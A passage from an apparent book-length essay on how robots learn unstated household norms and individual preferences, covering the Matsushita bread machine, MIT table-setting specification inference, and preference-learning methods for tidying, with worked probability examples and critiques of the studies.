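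Mondaca, a philosopher, agrees that the machine lacks the baker's skill but finds the social explanation incomplete. Bakers also know their surroundings intimately, and how they perceive them guides what they do next. A baker might see a dough as too wet and add flour. A machine with a timer and a temperature sensor can't detect this. The argument will be weaker against robots with cameras, which may well learn to tell wet dough from dry, but they would still need to find out what kind of bread the household likes.

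### Did anyone convert the baker's knowledge?

The management scholar Stephen Gourlay doubts that the twist made much difference. He argues in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation* that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, the rising and the baking, not on kneading. If so, the taste probably improved because of other changes the team made over those months, and people often credit the wrong cause when something finally works. But his claim about kneading seems too strong, because kneading affects how light or dense a loaf is, and few people separate texture from taste when they eat. Still, Nonaka and Takeuchi describe no trial in which the team baked the same dough with and without the ribs, so it's hard to say how much the twist contributed.

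Gourlay's other objection is more convincing. Even if the kneading was at fault, the engineers fixed it by redesigning the task, as engineers often do. British bakeries were already kneading large batches of dough by machine in the 1940s, though much of the other work remained a craft. Gourlay borrows a comparison with flight, which people achieved by redefining the problem after failing to copy birds. In his view, Tanaka learned by doing and the engineers designed a new process, and these two ordinary activities fully explain what happened without supposing that knowledge changed from one form into another.

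In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (2002), the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas goes further and argues that such a conversion is impossible. He applies Polanyi's account of attention to Tanaka, who relied on the feeling in her hands while she attended to the dough. If she turned her attention to the feeling, she would be thinking about kneading instead of doing it, and she could put only part of the skill into words. The rest of what she had learned would show only in her bread.

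Tsoukas still sees a use for talking about a craft. He compares "twisting stretch" to what teachers say to make a pupil notice something, such as "look at this" or "try it that way". On this view, the phrase drew the engineers' attention to a feature of kneading they had missed, but did not contain the skill. Nonaka and Takeuchi's own account supports him, because the phrase meant little to people who had never handled dough, and even with it the engineers needed months of being told "faster" and "stronger".

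Still, an engineer could draw the ribs and write down the propeller's speed and when to add the yeast, and a factory could then build half a million machines without sending anyone else to the hotel. Nonaka and Takeuchi are right that this knowledge became explicit, and it is what mattered to Matsushita. But memorising every drawing would not make anyone better at kneading bread by hand. The engineers had specified a different process with a similar result, not the skill that the baker and Tanaka had.

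The twist seems easier to put into words. The baker could have mentioned it if he had known it was unusual, and once Tanaka noticed it, she named it in two words. Collins similarly objects that the whole theory covers only knowledge that people happen not to have put into words. The theory works well for the twist, but it gives no reason to expect that an apprentice could bring back a baker's whole sense of what makes a loaf good.

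It is unclear how good the bread was. The first outsiders to judge it were relatives of people who had worked on the machine or managed the project, and they may have been generous. The sales figures show that half a million households wanted the machine, but not that their loaves matched the hotel's. Still, the argument about skill only requires the bread to be acceptable. A machine can produce a skilled result without having the skill, as long as people keep supplying the judgement it lacks.

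At Matsushita, people supplied much of that judgement before the machine reached the shops. Tanaka learned from the baker's demonstrations, gave the engineers verbal instructions, and corrected each version until she liked the result. These steps match the three ways of teaching a robot, except that people did all the learning and built what they learned into the machine. After the sale, each household supplied the rest of the judgement, usually without noticing.

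A robot that clears tables will be harder to support in this way because, unlike a bread machine, it has no closed case to limit what it can touch. If its owner has to stand beside it and decide what it may touch, the robot saves the owner little effort.

The baker's bodily skill was the most obvious thing the machine had to replace, and it came close to the same result by other means. The twist and the late yeast were unstated facts that the team discovered and built into the machine. The machine had no shared judgement of what makes good bread. It repeated the settings that Tanaka and her colleagues had approved, and the user decided whether each day's loaf was good enough. There was little need for agreement in the moment, because the machine worked with its lid shut and nobody had to share the task with it.

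## Learning to set a table from demonstrations

At Matsushita, Ikuko Tanaka learned from the baker and then told the engineers what to build. A group around Ankit Shah and Julie Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later tried to have a computer do the learning, on an easier task than making bread. In 2017, six people took turns laying a dinner table, 71 times in all, while motion-capture cameras tracked the tableware and their wrists. The eight possible items were a knife, a fork, a spoon, a mug, a water glass, a bowl, a dinner plate and a smaller plate. The food determined which of these went on the table, but each always had the same spot. The group wanted a program to work out from the recordings what counts as laying this table properly, so that a robot arm could do it too.

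### Copying actions and inferring rules

The simplest way to learn from a recording is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the demonstrator's movements. Training searches for the settings θ that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π_θ(action | observation)

Here π_θ(action | observation) is the probability that the network assigns to the movement the person actually made, given what the camera showed. The sum covers every moment of every recording. If three people out of four reached for the plate first, the best-fitting network starts with the plate three times in four. The formula doesn't represent why they did so. A robot trained this way tends to do badly in situations unlike those in the recordings. If no demonstrator knocked over the mug, a robot that does so has no example of how to recover.

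The alternative is to infer what the people were trying to do. A program starts with a set of candidate rules and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule), called the prior, is how probable the rule seemed before any demonstrations. P(demonstrations | rule) is how probable the demonstrations would be if people were following the rule. The program multiplies the two for each candidate rule, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. A strict rule gains the most from a demonstration that fits it, because it excludes more of what the person could have done instead.

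A robot can use the same theorem to infer a reward function instead of a rule. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) make the standard assumption that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β × reward). Here β describes how reliably people do what they prefer. At β = 0 they move at random, and at a high β they nearly always choose the best movement.

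### A plate, a bowl and a fork

Suppose people have only a plate, a bowl and a fork to put out. They can do so in six orders, and the rule "plate before bowl" allows three of them: plate, bowl, fork; plate, fork, bowl; and fork, plate, bowl. Suppose also that people are equally likely to choose any order their rule allows, and that "plate before bowl" and "no rule" start out equally probable.

With no rule, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. Under "plate before bowl", each of the three allowed orders has a probability of 1/3, so every demonstration that fits doubles the odds in favour of the rule. Starting from even odds, four such demonstrations raise them to 2⁴ = 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent.

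But if all four demonstrations use the same order (plate, bowl, fork), the rule "always this exact order" predicts each of them with certainty. It therefore beats "no rule" by 6⁴ = 1,296 to 1 and "plate before bowl" by 81 to 1. If the person laid the fork last only because the cutlery drawer is on the far side of the kitchen, the robot has mistaken a habit for a norm with great confidence.

A more sceptical prior doesn't help much. Dividing the prior for exact orders equally among all six would still leave odds of 216:1. The bigger fault is assuming that people choose afresh every time. Suppose instead that each person once picked an order at random and has repeated it ever since. The probability that one person demonstrates a particular order four times is then 1/6 even with no rule, and the odds for that exact order drop from 1,296:1 to 6:1.

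So one demonstration each from four people tells a robot more than four from the same person. This is good advice for a laboratory but less useful in a family, because its members copy one another and share a cutlery drawer. Even if everyone in the house lays the fork last, they may not care about the order. Laying it last is a norm by Bicchieri's test only if they expect it of one another, and recordings in which everyone does it don't show how anyone would react if someone didn't.

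### Keeping 25 rules in play

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) expresses the candidate rules for its table-laying experiment in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. The rules are built from three templates. The first covers what must always hold, such as keeping one's wrists clear of a centrepiece. The second covers what must happen eventually, such as the fork reaching its place if the meal calls for one. The third covers order, so "¬bowl U plate" means the bowl is not in place until the plate is. The true rule for this table was to avoid the centrepiece, put out everything the meal required, and place the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order, because they formed a stack.

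Their program doubled a rule's odds for each extra clause that a demonstration satisfied, rather than counting permitted orders as in the example above. This favours strict rules even more, because an exact order of three objects contains three clauses (one for each pair), so it gains a factor of eight per demonstration instead of six. To allow for slips, the researchers set the penalty so that one demonstration that broke a rule would cancel four that kept it.

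The program's rules reached more than 90 per cent similarity to the true one. But under one of the two priors the researchers tried on the dinner table, the most likely rule after all 71 demonstrations included a clause nobody had intended: the fork must go down before the spoon. People had put the spoon down first only four times. Shah and colleagues note that extra clauses about order don't produce incorrect behaviour. That is true of the finished table, but a robot that kept this clause would wait to put out the spoons if the forks were still in the dishwasher.

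Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, then asked how a robot should act when it can't be sure of the rule. They took the program's results after 30 demonstrations, when it was least certain. It still gave some probability to 25 different rules, and the true one was only the fourth likeliest. Their main method, minimum regret, scores each way of laying the table against all 25:

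score = Σ P(rule) × (+1 if the robot keeps the rule, −1 if it breaks it)

Suppose "plate before bowl" has a probability of 30 per cent and "any order" has a probability of 70 per cent. Putting the bowl down first scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while putting the plate down first scores 1, because it satisfies both rules. The robot therefore starts with the plate, even though "plate before bowl" is probably false. The researchers compared this method with following only the most likely rule, and with keeping just enough of the most likely rules to make up 90 or 70 per cent of the probability.

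| Method | Rules considered | Runs with a violation, of 20,000 simulated | Runs with a violation, of 20 on the robot arm | Different orders used in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 0 | 1,962 |
| Likeliest rules, 90 per cent | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4,253 |
| Likeliest rules, 70 per cent | 3 | 13 | 0 | 4,882 |
| Single likeliest rule | 1 | 10,080 | 8 | 10,215 |

The most likely rule lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so a robot following it failed about half the time. When the robot considered even two more rules, it made almost no errors. (Matheson (2020) reports six mistakes in 20,000 runs in the MIT News article *Showing robots how to do your chores*, but the published table lists three.) When somebody hid an object, the robot arm set out everything else and added the hidden object once it reappeared.

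This caution made the robot less flexible. There are 6,720 correct orders for the eight objects, and the minimum-regret robot used fewer than a third of them because it followed people's habits as well as their rules. That hardly matters at a dinner table, but it would matter more in a house where expectations conflict, since no action could satisfy them all. In an abstract test of such a conflict, the program followed a rule assigned a probability of 80 per cent and ignored two others assigned 5 and 15 per cent. It would likewise ignore a family member's wishes if they looked improbable.

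The researchers also told the program where each object belonged and which events to watch for, and they programmed the arm's movements in advance. The program had to learn only what must happen and in what order. A family also wouldn't have the true rule written down to count errors against.

### Letting the robot test a rule

In simulations for *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), Shah, Wadhwania and Shah found that a program that learned only from demonstrations could become confident of the wrong rule. They suspected that repeated demonstrations were to blame. Their remedy is to have the robot do the task in the way it is least sure about, ideally one with a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable, and have a person judge the result. For example, if the robot can't tell whether the plate must come before the bowl, it puts out a bowl with no plate. A single "yes" from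 the person refutes the rule that the plate must come first, which any number of identical demonstrations would have supported.

In the study, 27 people each gave two demonstrations and then judged three attempts by the robot. In the test runs that followed, the robot never set the table incorrectly. However, the most likely rule matched the true one for only 14 of the 21 people who taught a fixed arrangement, and for two of the six whose task made the knife and fork optional and prohibited the small plate. Six people are too few to prove much, though one would expect demonstrations to be least informative about optional and forbidden items.

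A robot that tests a rule also risks breaking it. This is harmless with an empty bowl, but a robot that isn't sure whether it may take a slow eater's plate shouldn't take the plate to find out.

### What people don't show

Recordings give little sign of what people refrain from doing, as with the open letter beside the bread. The MIT program could learn to avoid the centrepiece only because the researchers had already listed "wrist near centrepiece" among the events to track. It could not have learned a rule against licking the spoons, however many people followed it, because it could not represent that rule. A designer can't list everything that people would never do at a table.

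Preparing video for training can remove what evidence of norms it contains. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video to train robots, treats stretches in which the hands barely move as redundant. It trims them from the ends of each clip and discards any clip that is less than 70 per cent active. This is sensible for teaching movement, but it would probably delete footage of someone following a norm by standing at the table with still hands until an old man has finished his soup.

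Demonstrations also leave out people's reasons. Merker and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to show that they do. In the mathematics, the weight θ that the person gives to the laptop appears only multiplied by the attention β that they paid to it. If β is close to zero, every value of θ fits the recordings equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal whether the person cares about the laptop.

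Finally, there are rare situations. Suppose a friend with a nut allergy comes to dinner about twice a year, and on those evenings somebody washes the serving spoons again before laying the table. If an expectation matters in 1 episode in 200, the probability that 100 independent demonstrations never include it is

(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If an allergy calls for extra washing at about one dinner in 200, it would take about 600 demonstrations to have a 95 per cent chance of recording that washing even once. A household with fifty expectations that come up this rarely could record 100 dinners and still miss about thirty of them. One example may not be enough either, because a program that allows for mistakes in demonstrations could treat the extra washing as a mistake, and the video wouldn't show the allergy that explains it.

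### Adding words to the demonstration

Several recent systems let people talk as well as demonstrate. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), participants taught ball-game tactics to a program. Ten participants produced programs that scored above 80 per cent for correctness or completeness before any feedback. Nine of the ten had stated the purpose of actions, and seven had covered alternative outcomes, such as what to do if a shot is blocked. Silent recordings lack these reasons and rare cases. But people who explain well may also demonstrate well, so the explanations might not fully account for the high scores.

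*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with short instructions. If someone says "stay away" while guiding a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, neither the words nor the curve is clear alone. A language model compares the curve with the shortest path and completes the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". It then marks which parts of the scene matter, and training penalises the reward function for responding to anything else. This method predicted people's preferences up to 15 per cent better than an earlier way of using language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. When the instructions were ambiguous, the language model worked out the right meaning about three times in four. It had only a table, a laptop and a person to choose from, and a kitchen would add many more possible wrong answers.

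Merker and colleagues' program looks for aspects of a task that vary widely between demonstrations, then has the robot say something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and ask for more examples. In simulation, this recovered people's preferences faster than asking about aspects at random. The results with twelve real people were modest. Demonstrations they gave after hearing the explanation improved the robot's choices by about 2 per cent of the possible range, while demonstrations given without it made the choices slightly worse. Part of the gain came from giving certain new examples more weight on particular aspects of the task. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. The participants' workload didn't fall, and only five of the twelve preferred this method.

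Habits pose a further problem in homes because they vary very little. The program treats large variation as a sign that something may need explaining, and small variation as a sign that the person cared. If someone always puts the fork down before the spoon out of habit, the program would treat the order as something they cared about and have no reason to ask about it.

### Very large collections of video

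The other recent reply is to collect far more demonstrations. People can wear a camera while they work, which is much cheaper than steering a robot. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with five-fingered hands on up to 20,854 hours of such video, followed by a small number of robot demonstrations for each task. Its average score on tasks such as rolling up a shirt rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting people's hand movements fell by the same small amount each time the hours doubled. *HumanScale* (2026) found a similar pattern between 100 and 5,000 hours. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time after training on human video and 61.3 per cent after training on the same amount of recorded robot work, possibly because the human video covered more kinds of objects and homes.

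The company Dyna Robotics has used the most human video, over a million hours. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article, its robots' score on 14 tasks rose from 20 per cent with 1,000 hours of video to 53 per cent with a million. The score on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90 per cent.

A robot with that much experience may need very few examples of a new task. *HOST* (2026) describes a robot that learns a skill from a single video of a person, if it has already trained on many pairs of robot recordings. But one video is consistent with every rule the person followed in it, including any they followed by accident.

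Varied demonstrations do help robots ignore incidental details. Ma and colleagues trained a robot on four tasks, then changed the tablecloth and the lighting. The robot succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time without the human video and 67.5 per cent with 50,000 hours of it. Without the video, the old tablecloth had in effect become part of the task, much as the fork's place in the order did in the example above. Thousands of people lay forks and spoons in different orders, so a robot trained on video of them is unlikely to treat the order as important.

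But the same averaging removes the norms of a particular house. If one family in ten thousand leaves a chair empty for someone who has died, a robot trained on the other families' recordings would probably learn to lay that place too. As with training on the web, the robot still has to learn local expectations from the household itself, perhaps by comparing arrangements that its members like and dislike.

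The tests also measure little besides movement. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a robot earned equal credit for picking up a plate, passing it from hand to hand and standing it upright in a rack. It would have earned full marks even if someone had still been eating from the plate. Only about a tenth of their video came from homes, less than came from shops. Even the record of movement is incomplete, since Ma and colleagues record where the hands are, how they are turned and how far they are open, but not how hard they grip.

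The rules in the MIT table-setting experiment were unstated, but anyone could have explained them in a minute. The program learned them well enough to act on, though it also inferred a rule that didn't exist. Engineers supplied the robot's physical skills, but robots trained on large video collections have since learned much of this skill from demonstrations. The experiment tested very little shared judgement, because the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a properly laid table. It also didn't require people to agree with each other in the moment, since each person laid the table alone and nobody sat down to eat.

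## Learning where one household keeps its things

A robot that tidies a room has to decide where each object goes, and even people with similar belongings disagree about that. One person keeps mugs by the kettle and another keeps them in a cupboard. The robot can't learn which habit a particular household follows from video of thousands of other homes. Tidying has become the best-studied test of preference learning, partly because it is easy to check whether the robot put an object where its owner would have.

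### From an average home to one person's rule

Early research measured what people in general expect. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) showed 372 online workers an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen. The workers marked where they would find the object before and after someone tidied up, and where they would never find it. The survey covered 1,799 objects, and ten people judged each pairing of a type of object with a room. A place counted as correct if more than half of them chose it. A simulated robot then had to find and move the misplaced objects in a house without instructions. It put 30 per cent of objects in a correct place if it had trained on that kind of object, and 23 per cent if it hadn't.

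In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a robot learns from one person at a time. The person types a few examples: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarizes these as the rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then applies the rule to objects the person never mentioned.

In 96 written test scenarios, this method put 91.2 per cent of the objects the person hadn't mentioned where that person wanted them. The same language model scored 78.5 per cent without the step of writing a rule, and 45.6 per cent with no examples, when its guesses were sensible but often not what the particular person wanted. When people wrote the rules, the score rose to 97.5 per cent.

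A real robot put away 85 per cent of 240 objects correctly. Its overhead camera located 92.5 per cent of them, it recognised 95.5 per cent of those, and its movements succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time. These three figures multiply to 85 per cent, so all the errors came from seeing and handling the objects rather than from the rules. However, the researchers had built the scenarios around criteria such as colour, material and use, so a short sentence could usually capture the preference, whereas many people could not describe the arrangement of their own kitchens so briefly.

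### What one choice reveals

Other programs estimate a reward function from people's choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that a person's reward function gives to two options. If the scores are equal, the person picks each option half the time. As A's lead over B grows, the probability of picking A approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for slips and whims. When there are only two options, the formula follows from the assumption used earlier for demonstrations, that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(reward).

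Suppose a robot has to work out which of two types of person it lives with. A convenience-minded person scores keeping the mug beside the kettle 2 points higher than keeping it in the cupboard. An appearance-minded person, who likes a clear counter, scores keeping it beside the kettle 1 point lower than keeping it in the cupboard.

| Type of person | r(kettle) − r(cupboard) | Probability of choosing the kettle | Probability of choosing the cupboard |
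|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience-minded | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Appearance-minded | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The robot starts by treating the two types as equally likely, and then the person puts a mug beside the kettle. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this person is convenience-minded becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

A second mug beside the kettle would raise the estimated probability that the person is convenience-minded to 91 per cent, while a second mug in the cupboard would lower it to 35 per cent. The mug in the cupboard changes the estimate more because a convenience-minded person hardly ever puts one there, whereas an appearance-minded person leaves a mug out fairly often.

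Real programs usually give a weight to each feature of an arrangement, such as how easy things are to reach or how clear the counter is, rather than sorting people into two types. They adjust the weights to make the person's past choices as probable as possible, which takes many choices when there are many features. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that researchers end up pooling choices from many people, so the programs learn shared preferences and miss individual ones. Li and colleagues' own program learns from spoken instructions and from the changes people make to a room, whether or not they mean to teach anything. A mother who moves her mug back beside her chair may only want her coffee, but a language model can record the move as a preference and later merge it with others into a more general one.

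Praise and scolding are harder to use. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded a robot for doing better than they expected, rather than for doing well. A family might thank a robot for putting the mugs away in its first week and say nothing in its third week, though they like the result just as much.

### Four reasons for putting a thing somewhere

A program could probably predict where someone's teaspoons go from the reason they put the mug by the kettle. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) proposed four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, its owner uses it often and wants it within reach, it belongs with related objects, or most people would expect to find it there. They asked 63 people to drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate their satisfaction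 and their agreement with statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine."

The participants' layouts had little in common. The researchers compared every pair of participants by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of different placements they made between them. The average was 0.27, which means that two people placing ten objects each agreed on about four. Agreement was somewhat higher in the kitchen, where the sink and stove limit the sensible choices.

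People who said they had put things where they fitted, or had kept related things together, tended to be more satisfied. An increase of one standard deviation in either rating roughly tripled the odds of higher satisfaction, and the same increase in the rating for convenience nearly doubled them. The effect of following common expectations was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that common expectations mostly rule out certain placements, such as bleach beside the bread, and leave most of the arrangement open.

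The group then turned each reason into a formula and had a program search for the arrangement with the highest total:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Each f scores the arrangement between 0 and 1 for one reason, and each w is the weight that a participant gave that reason in the questionnaire. To score convenience, the program rates how often people use an object and how easy its place is to reach, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the square of the difference between the two ratings. It subtracts 0.01 for a constantly used mug (1) on an open counter (0.9) and 0.49 for the same mug in a high cupboard (0.3).

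The researchers tried this on four participants with different priorities. The program matched 90 and 80 per cent of their placements in the kitchen, but only 60 and 40 per cent in the living room. It put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms, and one participant's crackers in the fridge. With four participants, these figures are only a rough guide to how well the method would work in general.

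The questionnaire also relies on people knowing why they do things, but someone with a long-standing habit may give a good reason for it that has little to do with how it began.

### When to leave an object alone

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two options' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A program that compares only the cupboard with the shelf can therefore learn which is better for a half-finished jigsaw, but it can't learn that both are bad. To learn that, it also needs to compare them with leaving the jigsaw where it is.

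Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, added this option to a system called APOLLO. A small model, trained separately for each person and room on five earlier arrangements, gives a score to every surface and also to "unplaced". It turns the scores into probabilities:

P(place) = exp(score of that place) / sum of exp(score) over all places

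With two places, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If the two most probable places have nearly equal probabilities, APOLLO lets a large language model decide.

APOLLO got 61 per cent right on a benchmark of how real people arranged objects on or in single pieces of furniture, where every object had a place. A version of TidyBot's method got 44 per cent, though it saw only one earlier arrangement. Collin and Ayub then tested whole rooms in which some objects belonged nowhere.

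| Program | Objects with a place that it put there | Objects it correctly left unplaced | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Small personal model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO, which combines them | 25% | 47% | 39% |

The language model was better at choosing where objects should go and worse at leaving them where they were. All the scores are low, and the higher ones can be misleading. APOLLO scored 77 per cent for one type of user in the test, but a robot that did nothing would have scored roughly 72, because that user wanted about 72 per cent of the objects left out.

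A language model also invented the 30 users in these rooms, including one who loves clutter and one who repeats patterns, and nobody checked whether real people keep house like that. "Unplaced" meant only that an object had no part in the user's scheme for the room. The family's jigsaw does belong on the table until they finish it. To leave it there, a robot would have to recognise that someone was still using it, and this test didn't cover that.

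### Preferences that carry over to new tasks

A household won't want to teach its robot again for every chore. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that learns general rules from a short conversation. It begins with sample requests that have several acceptable answers, such as a drink to go with a sandwich. A language model works out how the answers differ (hot or cold, sweet or plain), asks the person about those differences, and writes rules like "Always serve drinks cold." If its choices later become less accurate than usual, it may ask another question. It adopts a new rule only if the rule does at least as well on the decisions the person has already judged.

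Thirty people aged 18 to 30 compared CLIPR with two other methods on kitchen requests. On familiar kinds of request, CLIPR chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. A program that kept the transcript of a similar conversation, without turning it into rules, scored 70 per cent, and one that learned from continual corrections scored 61. On new kinds of request, including some unrelated to kitchens, CLIPR scored 87 per cent, the transcript program 85 and the corrections program 81. Written rules helped most with familiar requests, and CLIPR's small lead over the transcript program on new ones could have been due to chance. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

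Choosing where objects go was harder. With simulated users and objects from *Housekeep*, CLIPR chose correctly 48 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a language model given no information about the user.

A person's wish also has to become a position that a robot can use. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), twelve participants watched a robot arm pack a box and then corrected it in two ways. In one, they held up an open palm to stop the arm, and a remote expert steered it while they talked. In the other, they gave a single spoken instruction, and a program matched its keywords to a position. The researchers then moved the other objects in the box and had the robot apply the correction again.

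The three tasks were shielding a fragile object from a heavy one, packing tightly or loosely, and putting related objects together. When participants first made the correction, the keyword program matched the expert on tightness and grouping, but the study could not show that the two were equally good on protection. After the objects moved, protection held up under both methods. Tightness improved, but only because the new layout happened to suit the stored positions. Grouping held up after the expert's corrections but got worse after the spoken ones.

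Kotapati and colleagues blame how their program stored the wish. It turned "group it with Object 2" into a fixed distance and direction, which may not mean "together" once Object 2 has moved. This is a real weakness, but it can't fully explain why the problem affected only the spoken ones, because the system stored the expert's corrections in the same form. The objects were also identical blocks that the researchers had only described as heavy, soft or fragile.

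Participants used fewer words with the keyword program than with the expert, and most found the two methods equally easy. Five thought the expert more reliable, three preferred the program and four saw no difference. A household might reasonably keep the expert for wishes that are hardest to put into a command.

### Reading a room as it stands

A robot can also learn from how people have already arranged a home, before anyone teaches it. Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind the table-setting experiments, worked out how in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. For example, if an unbroken vase stands in a busy walkway, someone has probably been taking care to avoid it.

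Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one day in ten, and a careful person on one day in a thousand. The chance that it is still standing after 30 days is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04 with the careless person and 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97 with the careful one. An intact vase is therefore about 23 times as likely if the person is careful, which gives the robot evidence of care even if nobody has mentioned the vase and it hasn't seen anyone walk past.

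The group's program does this for every feature of a room at once. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present room:

P(room | reward) = sum of P(past | reward) over every past that ends in this room

It then chooses the reward function that makes the room's current state most probable, after allowing for how plausible each function was to begin with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats that state as a choice, since the people who live there have in effect picked it over other possible states.

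Rohin Shah and colleagues tried the program in small simulated rooms. Told only to go to a door, the robot walked around the vase. Given no instructions, it saw two apples in a basket under some apple trees and picked more. They compared the program with a robot that avoided changing anything. In a room with a moving toy train, that robot broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. It also resisted putting a fresh battery in the train. The program saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that someone wanted to keep it running.

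The method failed on a vase in a far corner. The person had no reason to walk that way, so the vase would have stayed intact whether or not they cared about it, and the robot broke it on its way to the door. The robot avoided the vase when the program wasn't given the person's starting point, because the program then took into account routes that passed the vase. In a real home, some of the most precious things may be ones that nobody goes near, such as a box of letters on top of a wardrobe.

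These rooms were tiny grids. The researchers had listed every feature that might matter and given the program an exact model of how the world worked, including that vases break if someone walks into them. The program also needed an estimate of how long the person had been living there. Too long an estimate strengthened its inference about the vases but weakened its inference about the apples, because someone who had gathered only two apples in all that time couldn't have wanted them much.

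This method is awkward to use for tidying. The researchers note that the inferred reward function usually favours keeping things as they are, while a person giving an instruction usually wants something changed. A coat that has hung over a chair for a week may be there because its owner likes it there or because they have been too tired to hang it up. The researchers suggest that a robot might point out such conflicts and ask.

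### Reasons with no variable

Like the table-setting program, a program that learns weights can use only the features its designers listed. Suppose a woman keeps one mug beside the kettle because her father can't reach the cupboard. After four such choices, a program whose only features are convenience and appearance will assign a 99 per cent probability to her favouring convenience. It may then leave her own cups and the toaster out on the counter, where she doesn't want them.

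Fashae and colleagues found that between a fifth and a third of their participants' written explanations went beyond the four reasons as they had defined them. Small changes to the definitions would cover some of these extra reasons, but not the look of a room or the influence of other people. The convenience formula can also penalize placing an object for its looks. A vase that nobody uses (0) loses 0.81 points on an open counter (0.9), though its owner may have put it there to see it.

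*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has the same difficulty in another form. Its program learns to recognise preferences from labelled demonstrations of some tasks, then labels demonstrations of new tasks itself. In simulation it chose the right label 96.4 per cent of the time. But its designers had to list the possible preferences beforehand, mostly as pairs of alternatives, and the program has no way yet to mark that none of them applies.

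Rules in ordinary words are more flexible, because a language model can write "keep Dad's mug where he can reach it" even if nobody anticipated a rule of that kind. But someone still has to tell the model about Dad.

### People who disagree, and people who change

Most of these studies gave the robot one person to please. Suppose the convenience-minded and appearance-minded people from the earlier example live together, and a robot treats their choices as one person's. If they put away equal numbers of mugs, it will see mugs beside the kettle about 57 per cent of the time and conclude that the kettle scores 0.3 above the cupboard. A gap that small would describe someone who hardly minds where the mugs go, but both of them do mind. A robot that always picks the higher score would put every mug by the kettle and annoy the appearance-minded person each time.

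*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) keeps people's wishes separate. Each person can be for, against or neutral about each option, and can give arguments. If the wishes conflict, the program weighs the arguments to choose between them. This lets a good reason outweigh a strong feeling, but it favours people who argue well, and families settle many disagreements in other ways, such as taking turns or letting the person who cooks decide. If the mug belongs to one person, that may settle the question, so a robot also needs to know who owns what.

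The same person may also choose differently on another day. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that programs of this kind learn a person's state of mind at the time, which includes mistaken beliefs and passing urges as well as preferences. Someone who drops everything on the hall table after a night shift hasn't necessarily decided to keep things there. Other changes last. When a baby starts to crawl, for example, everything on the low shelves has to move. Some wishes, like those about being fed, can change within a minute.

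Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and CLIPR's safeguard against misleading answers depends on this. The system rejects a new rule if it does worse on earlier decisions. In a test with a simulated user who deliberately contradicted their real preferences, it rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. But if the family has changed its mind, the earlier decisions are out of date, and the safeguard could keep the old rule until enough new decisions had built up.

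### The cost of asking

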